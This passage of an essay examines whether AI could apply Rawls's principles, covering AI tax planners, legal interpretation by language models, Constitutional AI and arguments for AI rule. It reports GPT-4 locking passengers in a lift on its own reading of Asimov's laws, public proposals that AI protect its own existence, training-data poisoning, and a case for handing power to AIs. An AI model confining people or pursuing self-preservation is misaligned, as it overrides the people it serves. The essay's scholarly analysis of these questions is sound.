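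Tax is a better place to try the difference principle, because a tax system reaches everyone and is part of the basic structure of society. The tax system would still have to work alongside housing, schools and other institutions.

### Learning a tax schedule

Economists were already applying maximin to income tax when Rawls wrote his 1974 article. In *The AI Economist* (2020), researchers at the software company Salesforce introduced a learning system that designs tax schedules. Everyone in their simulation faces the same rates and brackets. In a fuller paper of the same name, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) describe simulated workers and a simulated planner that all learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A worker's reward rises with income after tax and falls with effort. The planner's reward is the measure of social welfare that the researchers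 choose.

The planner sets the tax rates, the workers adapt, and the planner adjusts. Each side's best move depends on the other's, which can easily make the learning unstable, so the researchers let the workers practise under random taxes before the planner began to optimise.

The researchers first tried the system in an economy where 100 workers chose only their hours. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax rates in such an economy, and the planner found nearly the same rates. They then built a small world in which four or ten workers gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for coins over ten tax years. Saez's formula doesn't give the best rates there, because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else.

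Zheng and colleagues had the planner maximize either an average of the workers' utilities, which gave less weight to workers who earned more before tax, or equality multiplied by productivity. With four workers, the planner beat the Saez schedule by over 8% on the first objective and over 12% on the second. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

Neither objective is maximin, and the difference can be large. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has everything, so equality can be measured as one minus the coefficient. For the three groups in the earlier example, equality times total income is about 56.7 under P and Q and 59 under R. Maximizing this product therefore selects R, the policy that is worst for both groups of unskilled workers.

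The simulation is still useful to a Rawlsian because it models how the fortunes of the best-off affect everyone else. Rawls draws a curve showing the prospects of the worst-off rising with those of the best-off, and the difference principle selects its highest point. Finding that point is an empirical matter. In the four-worker economy, raising the tax rate in a bracket that only the most skilled builder reached also reduced the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who sold her less wood and stone at lower prices. High earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax, which nobody had programmed them to do.

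However, these workers can't emigrate, hide income abroad or vote, and they differ in skill and location but never fall ill. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that any ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not behaving in ways the model leaves out. Zheng and colleagues said that their results were not ready for real policy and that they couldn't explain the schedules intuitively.

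### Learning from votes

A year later, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), the team behind Google DeepMind's vote-seeking system, tried to avoid choosing an objective. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they put people in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, from 2 to 10 coins each. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a referee shared it out. After ten rounds under each of two referees, the players voted on which to keep.

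The researchers used about 4,000 records of earlier play to train neural networks to imitate human players, including how they voted. A learning system then tested rules on these imitations, adjusting the rules to win more votes. New human players then compared its rule with three standard ones. It won 66.2% of the vote against equal shares, 60.8% against shares proportional to each player's contribution, and 54.5% against shares proportional to the fraction of their coins each player contributed. In the most unequal games, it had no reliable lead over this last rule.

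The winning rule was a stricter version of that last rival. It rewarded players for giving a large fraction of their coins, so someone who gave 2 out of 2 did well, but players who gave less than about half got almost nothing back.

For comparison, the researchers trained another system on simulated players who simply maximised their own returns. In unequal games, its rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, and the richest human players soon stopped contributing. Everyone ended up with less, including the players the rule had favoured. To serve the worst-off, as the difference principle requires, a program has to predict correctly how the better-off will respond, and in this case that took data from real people.

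Voting on principles also has problems. These players knew how many coins they had when they voted, so they could vote in their own interest, unlike people behind a veil of ignorance. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger to minorities. It was slight in a game where the poor outnumbered the rich, but in most societies a group such as disabled workers would be outvoted. Disabled workers would also do badly under the winning rule, because every player in the game was able to contribute, and the rule can't distinguish people who are unable to contribute from those who choose not to. The researchers say their results don't support "AI government", and that elected people should keep control of implementing policies.

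Koster, Pîslar and colleagues again trained a system on imitations of human players in a follow-up on managing a shared resource, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024). The system learned to be less generous when the resource ran low and to give defectors less for a time. The researchers studied its behaviour and wrote an explainable rule that performed about as well, which players preferred to the system.

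### Planners built on language models

More recent planners receive their instructions in words. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes tax rates for up to 100 simulated workers, and the same model plays the workers. Each worker has a skill level drawn from American census data and a short biography. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The planner reached about 90% of the highest welfare possible in the simulation when workers had long enough to adapt between tax changes.

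The planner's performance depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. In one comparison, it reached 84.9% with a prompt that told it both to explore new rates and to settle on the best ones, but 63% without the sentence about settling. In another version, the workers read the candidates' platforms and voted each year on whether to replace the planner. Their approval gives a tax schedule no authority over anyone, because the voters are characters played by a small language model from 2024.

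The researchers still chose the formula for the goal, a sum that gave more weight to workers with lower incomes. *TaxAgent* (2025) also tested a language-model tax planner in a simulated economy, and *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) continued the older approach with several groups. Better planners mostly make the choice of objective matter more. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model compared tax and pension policies by running them through a simulated economy. It was given two separate goals, neither of which mentioned the worst-off. When the goal was total welfare, the model raised income tax and made it more progressive. Welfare in the final year rose by 34.4%, while output fell by 11.1%. When the goal was a larger pension fund, the model nearly doubled the contribution rate, from 9.4% to 17.5%, and the fund grew by 87%.

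AI systems have also begun to write such requests. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), one AI system improved the instructions given to another, which wrote strategies for a game in which players collect apples and some of them have to clean. The original instructions gave high rewards per player as the only goal. When the experimenters scored the results by the worst-off player's total, the first system added a section on "Rawlsian Fairness (Maximin)", with a worked example, and told the second to have players take turns cleaning and never leave it permanently to the same ones.

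That is a sensible reading of maximin over a whole game, but it would fail over a single turn, because whoever is cleaning is worse off than the others. The system was also dividing chores among particular players, the kind of small-scale decision that Rawls kept outside his principle.

### Forecasts that nobody can make

All the tax planners choose a policy by predicting how people will behave under it, so Bay's objection to long-range prediction, which draws on Rawls and the philosopher Karl Popper, applies to them. Popper accepted conditional predictions about society, such as that a black market will develop if goods are short, the state controls prices and nobody punishes illegal trade. He rejected unconditional prophecies about where history is going. Long-range prophecy works for the solar system, which is isolated and repeats itself, but societies change as people learn things, and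 nobody can know in advance what people will discover.

Rawls gives the parties in the original position no reliable basis for estimating how likely different social conditions are. But his difference principle concerns people's prospects over a whole life, so a planner that applied it would seem to need forecasts for decades ahead. Few economists foresaw even how many people would work from home during the pandemic.

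Popper's distinction leaves room for tax planning, because "What would happen to low earnings if this rate rose by five points?" is a conditional question, although the answer becomes less reliable the further ahead it reaches. Rawls's remark about probabilities applies to parties whom he has deliberately deprived of information. His legislators know the economic facts, and he calls any moral theory that ignores consequences irrational. Human legislators need the same forecasts as a machine would. A parliament that sets the pension age is guessing about wages and lifespans forty years from now. If no one can make such guesses well, no one can apply the difference principle with much confidence, with or without a machine.

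A program may still make worse use of a bad forecast than a parliament would. A parliament usually debates a handful of proposals, while a program can search millions and return the one with the highest score, whose benefits the simulation has probably overstated. Strict lexical priority makes this worse. If the program estimates that the worst-off would get 13.1 under one policy and 13 under another, it must choose the first, whatever everyone else loses, even if its estimates could be wrong by 2. Programmers could tell it to treat such small differences as ties. A government could also set rates for only a year or two at a time, publish the program's forecasts, and compare them with what happened, which would show whether the program forecasts better than the government's own economists.

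## Who decides what the principles mean?

People who accept the difference principle can disagree about policies P and Q because they disagree about who the least advantaged are. The first principle is at least as open to interpretation. In Rawls's final wording, it entitles each citizen to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties". Suppose a society adopts that wording, and its parliament later caps what any person or group may spend on political advertising in the two months before an election. Someone has to decide whether the cap infringes a basic liberty.

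A wealthy campaigner would say that the spending cap violates the principle. Political speech is one of the most important basic liberties, and in a country of fifty million people it costs money to be heard. If the state can stop her from publicising her view of the government just before a vote, her liberties are not fully adequate. A supporter of the cap would point to the word "equal". If three billionaires can buy most of the advertising, other people's right to take part in politics is worth much less, and Rawls allows limits on a liberty for the sake of the liberties themselves. Rawls agreed with the supporter, and thought the US Supreme Court was wrong to strike down limits on campaign spending in 1976. But citizens who adopt his phrase don't have to adopt his opinion of American election law, and some of them may have voted for the phrase because they read it the other way.

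Rawls also explains why such disputes last. He uses the term "burdens of judgment" for the reasons reasonable people disagree even when they think carefully and in good faith. The evidence may be complicated, as it is on how many votes an advertisement changes. People can agree about which considerations matter and still weigh them differently. Words like "adequate" have no sharp boundary. Experience also affects judgment, so someone who grew up under censorship may fear the cap, while someone who watched a mine owner buy a local election may fear having no cap. These disagreements can arise without selfishness or carelessness, so they wouldn't go away just because a machine was free of both.

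Ronald Dworkin held that even hard legal questions usually have a right answer. If he was correct, a good enough machine might find it. But the losing side could confirm the answer only by the kind of reasoning on which the two sides already disagree, so they would need another reason to accept the decision.

Open wording can also help people agree. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that diplomats draft loose clauses so that states with different interests can sign the same treaty. Loose wording may also have allowed opponents and supporters of the cap to share a constitution. The paper uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model meets a term with several legitimate meanings and picks one, bypassing the argument that people would otherwise have had. One example is an Iowa school district that had to remove library books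 depicting "sex acts" in 2023 and asked ChatGPT about its catalogue instead of reviewing each book. The Bible is a borderline case under that rule, but a yes or no from the model hides that the rule could be read either way.

### A rule for reading the rule

The citizens could try to settle this with a rule of interpretation: where basic liberties conflict, prefer the reading that best protects democratic elections. Both sides would claim that the rule supported them. The citizens could add that elections need protection from domination by wealth, but someone would then have to define domination. If the cap is £50,000, officials can easily apply it to television spots, but they must still decide whether it covers a newspaper owner's editorials, or a singer who praises a candidate to ten million followers without being paid. And if nobody may challenge the £50,000 figure under the first principle,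 whoever picked it has decided what the principle means.

Each new rule is made of words that also need interpreting, so adding rules never settles what the principles mean. The regress stops when some person or body decides and the others treat the decision as final. The decision needn't be permanent, since a parliament can amend a law and a court can overrule itself. It only has to be final enough for people to know which rules apply to them at the next election.

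A language model that has to act on a rule will also stop the regress somewhere, whether or not anyone has authorised it to. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A passenger told GPT-4 that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. A couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that longer confinement might do more harm than good. Asimov's laws don't settle whether locking people up harms them, so GPT-4 chose its own interpretation, which changed during the scenario.

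### Candidates for the last word

None of the interpreters listed below is neutral, so the useful comparison is between the people who can correct an interpreter's mistakes and the people who can manipulate it for their own ends.

| Interpreter | Who can correct it | Who can capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters, and courts that can strike down laws | Sitting members and their donors |
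| Courts | Higher courts, later judges, constitutional amendment | Whoever appoints the judges |
| Citizens' assembly | Parliament, a referendum, a later assembly | Whoever frames the question and picks the experts |
| AI developer | Regulators, and customers who can leave | Its owners, its largest customers, its home government |
| The AI system | Whoever can retrain or overrule it | Its developer, people who plant material in its training data, whoever words the question |

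Members of parliament have an interest in the advertising cap. Voters already know their names, so a low cap may hurt their challengers more than it hurts them. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes John Hart Ely's theory of judicial review, which addresses this kind of problem. Ely, a constitutional lawyer, argued that courts should generally leave policy to the legislature but should step in when the political process has failed. The process can fail when people in power block the channels through which others could replace them, or when a majority keeps disadvantaging a minority that can vote but never wins. On this theory, a court has a better claim than parliament to decide whether the cap is compatible with equal liberties, although parliament may have the better claim on tax rates.

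Judges depend on whoever appointed them and can rule only on the cases people bring. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot, so they have no seats to defend and are hard to bribe in advance. But somebody else selects the experts they hear. The assembly also disbands afterwards, so when the singer's case comes up the following year, nobody can ask it what it meant.

A single person can capture a developer. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, reporters found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts when users asked about divisive political topics, and treated his views as guidance. Katyal worries about a less visible kind of capture. Private contractors now build many of the systems governments use, and minorities are often poorly represented in the data, so a system can reproduce the majority's neglect even though nobody voted for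 it. She wants AI systems to face a form of judicial review for the same reason Ely wanted it for legislatures.

The AI system itself is an appealing interpreter because it seems impartial. Coan and Surden (2025) connect this apparent neutrality to legal formalists' hope, going back at least to Jeremy Bentham, of removing the judge's subjectivity from judging. But outsiders may be able to influence a model easily. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports a speaker's warning that people can plant false facts in a model's training data by editing obscure web pages.

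It is unclear what giving an AI final authority to interpret the principles would involve. If officials can overrule it or have it retrained, they hold the final authority. If nobody can, a mistaken reading of the first principle would be permanent, even one that takes away the liberties people would need to reverse it.

Most constitutional democracies divide this job among several bodies. Parliament passes the cap, a court reviews it, and the people or their representatives can amend the constitution if they find the court's answer unacceptable. Someone who gains control of one of these bodies doesn't automatically control the others. This protection would weaken if the same model drafted the bill, briefed the judges and wrote the assembly's reading pack, even if people made every formal decision.

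### Principles written by companies

AI companies already write principles for their own systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles to guide training. As He and colleagues describe it, the developers start with a model that follows any instruction and give it harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each response against one randomly picked principle, and the original model rewrites the response. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the rewritten responses. This new model produces pairs of answers, and a model judges which answer in each pair better fits a randomly picked principle. The developers use those judgments as the reward for further training.

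Under one of the principles used in Constitutional AI, a model had to choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Before any member of the public asked it a question, the model therefore had to decide many times what freedom and equality require. Legislatures leave debates and drafts that later interpreters can consult, and courts publish their reasons. He et al. find no comparable record in Constitutional AI.

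Anthropic's researchers picked the original principles in the company's constitution for research purposes. Anthropic has since rewritten the constitution, and OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, for its own models. Each company writes its document, trains its models on it, and can change it.

Anthropic has also asked the public. In Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment it ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 American adults used an online platform called Polis to propose principles and vote on one another's. They submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Polis sorts participants into groups with similar opinions. The organisers kept the statements that reached a threshold of agreement within those groups and rewrote them in the form used for training ("Choose the response that is more...").

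The participants wanted different things. One statement was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers shouldn't train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A few people proposed that the AI should protect its own existence at all costs. The organisers filtered out many of the conflicts and the unserious entries, but He and colleagues argue that some conflicts remained, and that the process had no good way to tell a bad-faith proposal from an unpopular minority view. Some of the final principles were also very vague, such as a preference for the "most acceptable" response, so the model still had to decide what was acceptable even though a thousand people had helped to write the text.

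The lawyer Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that a constitution drafted by a company can't give AI systems authority over the public, however good its contents. Publishing the principles lets people see what a system is supposed to do, but the company still asks everyone to trust it with political choices, and the principles don't come out of any particular community's shared life and arguments. Abiri proposes that each jurisdiction draft its own AI constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and that developers be required, or at least given strong reasons, to use it when they train any frontier model that operates there. He presents this as a thought experiment that assumes AI will transform power relations and that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim.

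His scheme also includes AI courts, and it needs something like them because of the regress. A public text is as open to interpretation as a private one. If citizens wrote "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties" into an AI constitution and left the rest to the developer's training process, the developer would decide whether the model helps a campaign get around the advertising cap.

A company could set up its own court, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which gives reasoned rulings on what may appear on the company's platforms. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, accepts that such bodies make decisions less arbitrary. In his view, they can justify how a company uses its power but not why it should have that power. He uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean the public's belief that an authority is rightful, and people can believe this of an authority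 that has no right to rule. His conclusion also holds if legitimacy means actually having that right. A well-run appeals board gives Meta no more standing to interpret a nation's principles than the helpful neighbour had to collect the tenant's £400.

### How steadily do models read?

He and colleagues measured how far language models agree about what written principles require. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules and had five open models judge whether responses in a thousand real conversations complied with each one. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. On two of those rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One was about desiring only humanity's benefit, and the other was about equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination, which is close to the subject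 of Rawls's principles.

The figures overstate how much the models disagree, because one dissenter out of five counts as a disagreement here. If each model independently had a one in five chance of departing from the usual reading, the panel would split about 67% of the time. For the panel to split 85% of the time, each model would need to depart from that reading about a third of the time, which is still a lot for a rule about equality.

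The researchers then told all five models to interpret the rules by the same method, one of twelve based on legal practice. One method, for example, keeps to the narrow meaning of the words, and another reads them broadly in light of their purpose. Sharing a method usually reduced disagreement, though on some rules only a few of the methods helped. But someone still has to choose the method, and that choice decides the verdict in some conversations, because the narrow and broad methods gave opposite verdicts there. When they weren't assigned a method, the models tended to read rules broadly.

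He and colleagues also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules. For this test, a single judge model applied each of the twelve methods in turn, as if it were twelve interpreters. If a share *p* of them say that a response complies, the disagreement score is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The score is 0 when they all agree, 1 when they split evenly, and about 0.41 when one of twelve dissents. One original rule required a response to "respect the right to freedom of thought, conscience, opinion, expression, assembly, and religion", and its average score was 0.317. The revised rule, which prohibited content that violates this right, scored 0.051.

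Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but this is open to doubt. Suppose a citizen asks a model to help write a political advertisement and it refuses. The refusal satisfies the revised rule because it contains nothing that violates her freedom of expression, but it arguably fails to respect that freedom. The revision may have made the rule clearer partly by weakening it. He and colleagues say that more consistent judgments needn't match what the rule's author intended.

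A single model can also give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) created 500 questions from American appeal cases in which a judge had dissented. They put each question to three models 20 times, with identical wording and the settings that should make the answers most repeatable. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43%, and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

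All three models wavered on a question about free speech in commerce. The legal test was whether a restriction went further than the state's purpose required, which is very like the question about the advertising cap. Each model found that the restriction passed this test in some answers and failed it in others, and upheld it or struck it down accordingly. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently each time, as Rawls says reasonable people do. Unlike the models, though, a judge who changed her mind from one day to the next would be expected to explain why.

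The wording of a question can change the answer as well. In an insurance case, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". He reasoned that models trained on so much everyday writing should reflect how people use the word. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Prompting from the bench*, using 138 insurance disputes. They asked 15 models about each dispute with nine different wordings, including one that put "no" before "yes" and one that asked whether the customer was *not* covered. Small changes like these could reverse a model's conclusion, so a party to a dispute could try different wordings until a model gave the answer they wanted. The models' answers also agreed, at best, moderately with those of 1,338 people.

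On the other side, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a study that asked people and models to rate statements such as "a taco is a sandwich." The typical person's rating was 21 to 23 points from the crowd's average. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away and Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9, so the models tracked ordinary usage about as well as one person. That is a respectable result, but a court could do better by asking a hundred people.

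All these models are now old, and newer ones probably waver less. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests whether models can avoid both applying rules too rigidly and using discretion that has no basis in the law. GPT-5.6 avoided both faults in about 94% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 84%, and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, in 34%. But a benchmark needs an answer key, so it can only measure how well a model does on questions whose answers the benchmark's makers think they know. A government couldn't use a high score to decide which reading of "fully adequate" to prefer.

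Models and judges may also differ in which features of a case affect their decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tried on 31 American federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision fit precedent better. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, while the reverse was true of the judges. Instructing GPT-4o to behave more like a human judge made no difference. Whether this counts for or against the model depends on whether sympathy is a bias or a way of noticing something the rule left out, and people disagree about that too.

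### One reading for a whole country

If every office in a country used the same model, every citizen would get the same reading of the principles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this could be worse than the disagreement that He and colleagues want to reduce. They argue that when models interpret equality differently, people can see that it has several defensible readings, but a reading shared by every model looks like the only one.

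A small experiment in Thailand suggests how this could happen. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 answers from a mock bar exam. On ten of the answers, the official marking rules covered everything that mattered, and all the markers roughly agreed. The examiners disagreed on a question where some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code it depended on, which the rules didn't cover. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

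Of the 26 models, 22 sided with the two more generous examiners or came close, three landed in between, and one came near the strict examiner but did not consistently mark the same way. Models from different companies and of different sizes behaved alike, and the more capable ones were no closer to the strict reading. The study has only three examiners and a handful of disputed answers, so one unusually severe marker could account for the split. But the strict reading was defensible and came from a qualified examiner, and it would have disappeared if the models had done the marking.

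A shared leaning would matter more in constitutional cases. *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions* (2024) compared GPT-4's arguments in Italian constitutional cases with those of the parties and the court, and found that GPT-4's arguments tended to be closest to those of the side that had brought the challenge. A judge with that leaning sits alongside colleagues who lack it, but there would be no such colleagues if one model handled every case.

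The reply is that variation among human officials is often just unfair. If one widow gets home care and another in the same condition doesn't, because different officials handled their files, the second has a real complaint, even if both officials hold reasonable views. *The Judge Variable* (2025) points out that it is hard to test consistency by giving many judges the same case, because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner described a similar experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should govern a case. The human judges reached inconsistent results and made some mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made none.

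This reply is convincing when the meaning of a rule is already settled. The rules in Posner's experiment had correct applications, so the judges' variation was error. The reply is much weaker when the meaning is still open, because variation is then useful. As Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention, one of the US Supreme Court's main jobs is to step in where federal law is no longer uniform. When lower courts disagree, the Supreme Court can see that there is a question to answer.

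Suppose officials in 200 districts allow the singer's unpaid praise of a candidate, while officials in 100 count it towards the cap. Some campaign will complain that its rival is being treated more leniently, and the courts will have to say what the law is. They will hear both readings and give reasons, and parliament can change the law if it dislikes the result. If all 300 districts use a model that allows the praise, campaigns are treated equally from the first day, but the question may never reach a court. A campaign could still sue, but it would be challenging the same decision in all 300 districts, even though nobody had thought about the question.

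American courts are some way from this. Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* reports that 61.6% of the 112 federal judges who replied to a survey in late 2025 used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5.4% used one daily. Fewer than a quarter of the judges approached replied. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models aren't yet fit for interpretive work in judges' chambers. Posner expects judges to rely on them increasingly behind the scenes, but when a case could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

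The two sides are compatible up to a point. A model could apply readings that a court or legislature has already settled, and people could keep the open questions. But it can be hard to tell which questions are open. One cheap way to look for them is to run several models on each case and measure their disagreement, with a score like the one He and colleagues used. In the Thai study, however, most of the 26 models agreed on the answers that divided the examiners, so a panel of models could easily miss the questions that most need a human decision. To find those, some officials would have to keep deciding a sample of cases themselves before seeing the model's answer.

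## If an AI applied the principles better than people do, should it govern?

Governments often fail for reasons unrelated to the meaning of their principles. Suppose a society has adopted Rawls's two principles and agrees well enough on how to interpret them. Its parliament still passes tax bills that do little for the poor, because of bad forecasts or effective lobbying. Its care rules leave out people whom everyone would have included if they had thought of them. Now suppose an AI working through the same bills makes a third as many mistakes. The society would be foolish not to ask for its advice, but whether to give it power is a separate question.

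Philosophers debated a version of this question long before computers existed. They call rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly "epistocracy". Plato wanted philosophers to be kings. Modern epistocrats usually propose something milder, such as extra votes for well-informed citizens or a test that people must pass to vote.

### The argument from better results

The case for AI rule has three premises:

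1. There is a standard of justice, so some political decisions are better than others.
2. The AI would meet that standard more reliably than any person or assembly.
3. Power should go to whoever would meet the standard most reliably.

If all three premises are true, the AI should govern. In a Rawlsian society the first is only partly true, because when the principles allow several policies equally, the AI has no better answer to find. But many decisions do violate the principles, including many of the most harmful ones.

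The argument depends mostly on its third premise. The philosopher David Estlund rejects this premise but acknowledges that if some people know what we ought to do together, that seems a strong reason to give them the power to see that we do it. Instrumentalists about authority accept the premise outright. Richard Arneson, for example, holds that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over other people, and that we should judge a form of government entirely by its results.

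Jason Brennan reaches a similar view in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He argues that citizens can complain about laws that ignorant voters impose on them, just as a defendant can complain if the jurors who convicted him ignored the evidence. He concludes that epistocracy isn't perfectly just, but that it is less unjust than universal suffrage and probably produces juster results. Brennan has human voters in mind. Arandjelović goes further in *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions* and defends using AI to replace democratic systems rather than repair them.

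Democrats can reply on the same ground. People know their own lives, so a government they control should serve them better. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that democrats must also show that experts can't get the same benefit another way. An AI could ask a widow what help she needs without giving her a vote. A vote would also give a human government a motive to listen to her, but a machine that already aimed to treat her justly wouldn't need that motive. This defence of democracy therefore depends on whether anyone could be sure of the machine's aims.

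### Adelstein's handoff

Matthew Adelstein made an unusually direct case for AI rule in June 2026, while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, published under his pen name, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He expects them to surpass people in virtue, because people can build them with moral aims in mind, whereas humans evolved without any such aims guiding the process. He also expects them to be more intelligent and much faster, which would matter if technology were changing too quickly for human deliberation to keep up.

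His other main reason is the record of human moral error. Almost every society we know of has oppressed people on irrelevant grounds or tortured prisoners, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no mistake on that scale. Better advice might not correct such mistakes. He thinks most people would ignore an AI that told them the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency.

Adelstein doesn't propose handing over power now. He says Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, although he suspects he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. He wants AIs to meet six conditions first. There must be strong evidence that they have no hidden aims. They must be very good at moral philosophy, which one could check partly by asking professional philosophers. They must be willing to change their values in response to good reasons, and their preferences must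 otherwise be stable. They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they take on, and vastly more intelligent than people before they take on most of them. They also need a record of good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the important decisions in consultation with them.

In response to the complaint that this would disenfranchise humanity, he argues that most future minds will probably be digital, and that humans left in charge might ignore digital minds' interests. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, though he warns against taking the number literally. If digital minds had political rights, they would outvote humans under ordinary liberal rules. He also proposes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and the AIs decide what happens to the rest of the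 universe.

This reply depends on digital minds having interests, which nobody has established. It also changes the subject, as a reader objected on Forethought's website, because giving rights to many digital minds is different from putting one AI in charge of everyone. Digital citizens are also easy to copy, so if each copy has a vote, whoever pays for enough copies can control the election.

A society that already has principles faces a more basic difficulty. Adelstein wants the AIs to pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is, and otherwise a reasonable compromise among human values. Suppose a Rawlsian society hands its two principles to such a machine. After five years of reflection, the machine becomes a utilitarian and introduces the large incentives that the difference principle had ruled out. Adelstein could welcome this as moral progress, but the citizens' constitution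 would have changed without an amendment. His essay is therefore mainly an argument for letting AI choose the principles. A machine that kept to the citizens' principles would avoid this problem, but Adelstein's main reason for a handoff, that people's present values are probably mistaken, would not support a handoff to that machine.

### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund thinks the third premise rests on a mistake he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he replied to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" One could ask the same of the neighbour who collected the tenant's £400. Something has to connect the expertise to the authority. The expert's being right isn't enough, because reasonable citizens could doubt it, and Estlund holds that a justification for ruling people must be one that all reasonable points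 of view can accept. He says in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that this approach draws heavily on Rawls.

In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan answers that "because I know best" sounds like a much better reason to rule than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that a test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy from the start. Thomas Mulligan has argued that the test would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy, because somebody can always raise an objection that counts as reasonable.

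This is a serious problem for Estlund. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he concedes that a majority bosses people about just as a panel of experts would, and that some bosses are legitimate. So he needs a difference between majorities and experts, and he describes one in *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019). In a democracy, each of us is subject to the will of other people, but nobody has legal power over another person without that person having the same power in return. He calls this symmetrical subjection. If people have a right against being ruled asymmetrically, that right would explain why a majority may make laws and a panel of experts may not.

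AI rule fits this idea awkwardly. Power among the citizens would be symmetrical, because none of them would have any over the others. Whether the AI would break that symmetry depends on whether it counts as someone. Traffic lights, for example, replaced police officers at junctions without subjecting drivers to anyone new. But the engineers who train and maintain a governing AI are people, and they would have a power over everyone else that nobody had over them.

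Estlund also concedes that the right against asymmetrical rule might lapse if voters were bad enough and the alternative enough of an improvement. This concession matters more for machines than for professors. He draws an analogy with the right against interference, which he suggests lapses when a person falls below some threshold of competence and interfering would prevent sufficiently serious mistakes. For example, we may stop a small child from drinking bleach, but we may not confiscate an adult's cigarettes. The case for interference may be even stronger in politics, because a voter's mistakes also hurt other people. Estlund thinks democrats need an answer to this argument and may have one.

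An AI could easily be much more competent than a parliament, but on Estlund's account that isn't enough to justify letting it govern. A parliament doesn't fall below a threshold of competence because a machine makes a third as many mistakes, just as a chess club's best player doesn't become incompetent when a grandmaster joins. To use Estlund's concession, a defender of AI rule would have to show that the parliament was already unfit to govern.

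Brennan avoids the fallacy in another way, which Caplan praises in the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan claims only that incompetent people are not entitled to rule others, not that experts are entitled to rule because of their expertise. If all human voters turned out to be incompetent, this tenet would give a reason to remove them from power but not to appoint anyone in their place, so an AI would still need a separate justification for ruling.

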